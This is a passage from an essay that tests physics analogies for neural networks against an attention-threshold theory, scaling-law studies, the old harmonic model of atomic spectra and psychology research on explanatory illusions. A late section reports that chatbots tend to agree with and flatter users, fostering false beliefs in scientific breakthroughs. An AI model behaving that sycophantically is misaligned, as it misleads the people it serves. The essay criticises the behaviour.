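tokens near that value. With 1,024 tokens, this is about 430 tokens when β is 0.5 and 32 when β is 1. At β = √2, or about 1.41, it is a single token. Beyond that point, a handful of the highest scores take most of the attention.

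The borrowed model needed one correction. Derrida's energies are independent, but attention scores are correlated because tokens can resemble one another. Whatever the scores have in common cancels out of the proportions, so it doesn't help any token stand out. If the tokens have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of ρ, the threshold becomes

critical β = √(2/(1 − ρ))

which is 1.41 for unrelated tokens and 2 for tokens with a similarity of 0.5. At twice the threshold, the squares of the proportions add up to ½ on average, as if each token attended to only two others.

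Below the threshold, every token receives nearly the same average of the whole text, and after enough layers the tokens become indistinguishable. Above it, each token attends to a few others picked at random, and training becomes unstable. Transformers' skip connections add each token's earlier activations back to the layer's output, which keeps the tokens distinct if the connections are strong enough. One can use the theory to calculate the required strength for a network of any given depth.

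Giorlandino and Goldt calculated a map of these regions for a 60-layer version of BERT, then trained two networks from each region on short children's stories. The networks from the two problem regions failed to train, as predicted. The researchers also measured how similar the tokens became from layer to layer, and the results closely followed the calculated curves. The theory is exact only for infinitely long texts, so they added corrections for real ones.

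This does well on most of the five-part test. The energies correspond to scores and the inverse temperature to the scale of the weights, and one can measure both. The formula from the source holds in the target because programmers wrote it into the attention layer. The predictions could have failed, and one can intervene by changing the initial weights. But the threshold is the same whether the network is later trained on children's stories or tax law, so the theory can explain why a network is able to learn but not what it learns.

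### General laws and particular networks

Most successful theories of this kind have the same limit. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) had used similar methods to predict how deep a simpler network can be and still be trainable. In one range of initial weights, the difference between two inputs shrinks by a nearly constant factor at each layer. If the factor is 0.95, the difference falls to 37% of its size about every 19.5 layers. The theory predicts this depth scale, and experiments showed that networks could be trained up to about six times that depth, or 117 layers in this example. The rule held for both handwritten digits and colour photographs. Schoenholz and colleagues valued it for being independent of the data, but for the same reason it can't explain what distinguishes a digit recogniser from a network trained on photographs.

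A recent theory does take the data into account. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how quickly a language model's loss falls as its training text grows. They start from the fact that words far apart are only weakly correlated. If the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as 1/n^c, and random error in measuring it from P tokens falls as 1/√P, a model can detect correlations up to a distance of about P^(1/(2c)). Uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as the usable context grows, in proportion to 1/n^h. Putting these together gives

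loss above the floor ∝ P^(−h/(2c))

For a collection of children's stories, they measured c = 0.88 and h = 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times more text should therefore remove about 35% of the loss above the floor. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 and the reduction about 28%. The losses of models trained from scratch matched both figures within the margins of error over most of the range tested.

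The evidence for this account has two limitations. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated h from the losses of trained models, though several architectures gave consistent values. Their tests reached only a few tens of tokens of usable context, far less than large models handle. Still, the account changes with the training data and has no parameters adjusted to fit the learning curve. It explains only a rate of improvement, however. Two models with the same loss could have learned quite different things, and the exponent wouldn't show the difference.

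*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a document's activations at each layer by two numbers: how far they are from those of other documents, and how many directions they vary in. The paper plots these numbers for 8 trained language models and 156 networks with random weights in their layers. All the trained models entered one small region within the first few layers and stayed there, whereas most of the random networks drifted away. The trained models came from four institutions and had different training data, so a network's position on the diagram can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one but reveals little about what the network has learned. Similarly, matter in one phase can have many different compositions.

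Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of circuits inside networks to biology. They write that a mechanics of learning would be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". They expect the two fields to help each other, for example by working out when networks should represent features as directions. Both approaches have already contributed to understanding modular addition networks. Researchers found the waves by examining the internals of trained networks, and theorists then explained why training produces them.

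### Atoms as tuning forks

Nineteenth-century physicists seemed to have an equally good reason for comparing atoms to tuning forks, since both give off sharp frequencies. A simple vibrating system such as a string has overtones at whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency, so physicists looked for the same pattern in atomic spectra.

They found some. In 1871 the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney showed that three of hydrogen's visible lines fit the 20th, 27th and 32nd overtones of a single fundamental with great precision. Balmer's formula, published 14 years later, makes it possible to see what had happened. In terms of frequency, the formula is proportional to ¼ − 1/n², and multiplying this by 144 gives:

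| n | Frequency as a multiple of the supposed fundamental |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 27 |
| 5 | 30.24 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 33.06 |

The three matches are exact only because 4, 9, 16 and 36 all divide 144. The line for n = 5 falls between two overtones. The lines in the series also crowd together and never pass 36, while a string's overtones continue upwards at equal intervals. In 1881 the physicist Arthur Schuster compared the spectra of several elements with what chance would produce, and found no good evidence of harmonic ratios. Quantum theory later explained each line by the difference between two energy levels of the atom, so the lines are not overtones of a fundamental frequency.

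The search had some value because it made physicists look for numerical order in the spectra, and the order was real even though it wasn't harmonic. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this kind of analogy limits research as well as guiding it. It also warns of a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy can become entrenched because researchers keep producing data that conform to it. A waviness score that counts any ripple as a wave would make it easy to keep producing such data.

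Researchers knew more about attention when they borrowed from physics than physicists knew about atoms in 1871. The formula that attention shares with Derrida's model is part of the attention layer's definition, so researchers only had to work out what follows from it. Nobody in 1871 could inspect an atom. Physicists knew that spectral lines had sharp frequencies, and they used the analogy to guess at the cause.

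### Why a mapping feels like an explanation

Stoney had precise measurements, and the match must have been persuasive. Psychologists have found that people can feel they understand something on much less evidence.

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported twelve studies of what they named the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 Yale graduate students rated how well they understood 48 things, including zips, locks and helicopters. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they tried to answer questions such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. The result held for other groups of students and other devices. People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, and of procedures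 and film plots.

The illusion was strongest for devices whose parts are easy to see. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out while looking at an object for something they already know. Wave analogies seem likely to produce a similar mistake. Almost anyone can picture ripples crossing on a pond, and people can easily mistake that clear picture for knowledge of the network.

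The basic finding, that explaining something lowers people's ratings of their own understanding, has held up well. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, extended it to government policies and reported that explaining a policy also moderated people's opinions about it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated these experiments with about 1,000 people, explaining again lowered the ratings but did not moderate opinions.

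An irrelevant detail from a more basic science can also make an explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that just restated the finding. Some versions also included irrelevant information about brain scans or brain regions. On a scale from −3 to 3, 81 people with no training in the subject rated bad explanations an average of −0.73 without the neuroscience and 0.16 with it. The neuroscience hardly changed their ratings of good explanations. Taking a neuroscience course didn't protect 22 students from the effect. Among 48 experts, the irrelevant neuroscience didn't raise ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered ratings of good ones.

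Several groups have replicated this result. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor (2016), in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, found a similar effect in other sciences, where people also preferred explanations with irrelevant information about smaller parts or more fundamental processes. Physics is the most fundamental science, so it may make an account of neural networks more appealing than it should be. There is less support for the related claim that pictures of brains make a text more convincing. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect.

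Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The nonsense math effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two real research abstracts. To one abstract, chosen at random, he added a final sentence about a mathematical model, with an equation from an unrelated paper. The abstract with the equation got the higher score from 62% of people trained in the humanities and social sciences, and from 46% of those trained in mathematics, science or technology. The experiment was small and tested one added sentence. Equations can also put readers off. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson (2012) found that biology papers with more equations per page received fewer citations.

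None of these experiments used analogies between physics and neural networks, so applying their results here is an inference. A wave analogy typically offers a visible mechanism, terms from a more fundamental science and an equation, and the experiments found that each of these raises confidence or approval without improving the explanation. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure is also a remedy, because writing out the steps of an explanation shows which ones are missing. Doing this for semantic wave functions shows that the explanation stops using the wavelengths halfway through.

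### Theories written with a chatbot

Chatbots have made it much easier to produce a theory with all of these attractions. By 2025, a growing number of people believed they had made a scientific breakthrough while talking to one, and most were wrong. A chatbot can write fluently in the vocabulary of any two fields, and it tends to agree with the person using it. After weeks of encouragement, that person may no longer find it odd that an equation adds quantities with different units.

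One sensible check is to show the theory to a different model, with no memory of earlier conversations, and present it as someone else's work, since models tend to praise a user's own ideas. It helps to decide in advance how much weight to give the answer. A harder check is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish its predictions, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. It is best to contact specialists only after this, with the shortest and plainest account possible.

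These checks are open to objections. Some models praise weak work even when it is presented as a stranger's, and on obscure subjects they may accept whatever the prompt assumes. Requiring a new prediction also excludes some real science. Darwin's theory succeeded in large part by explaining facts that naturalists already knew, and a simpler theory with the same predictions as an old one can be a real advance. The checks can also pass claims of no scientific interest, such as "there are 20 people in this room", which is specific, testable and possibly new.

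The objections are fair as philosophy of science, but the exemption for Darwin does little to help a wave theory of neural networks. Experiments on networks are cheap and quick, as Simon and colleagues emphasise, and anyone can read every weight, so an author who has a wavelength in mind can measure it. Claiming the exemption is also poor evidence of deserving it, because someone misled by an analogy would probably claim it too.

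In *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong*, a post on the blog 4 gravitons, a former physicist who is now a science journalist describes another warning sign. Strangers send him breakthroughs they claim to have made with AI, although he no longer follows the research closely enough to check them. Anyone who had read the papers in the field would know which few specialists could judge the idea, so sending it to him suggests that the sender hasn't read them.

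This is evidence about authors, but AI systems also produced major results in 2026. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with a computer-checked proof. The same former physicist had publicly challenged AI to extend a calculation in particle theory to a ninth level of precision. Anthropic did it for about $1,000 with a publicly available system. He found this impressive but not astonishing, since the method was already known and another group got most of the result around the same time with much less help from AI.

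Both results could be checked without trusting the AI system or the people using it. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the particle calculation was unusually easy to verify. A theory that a network works by interference has no such built-in check, so its author, human or not, has to provide one.
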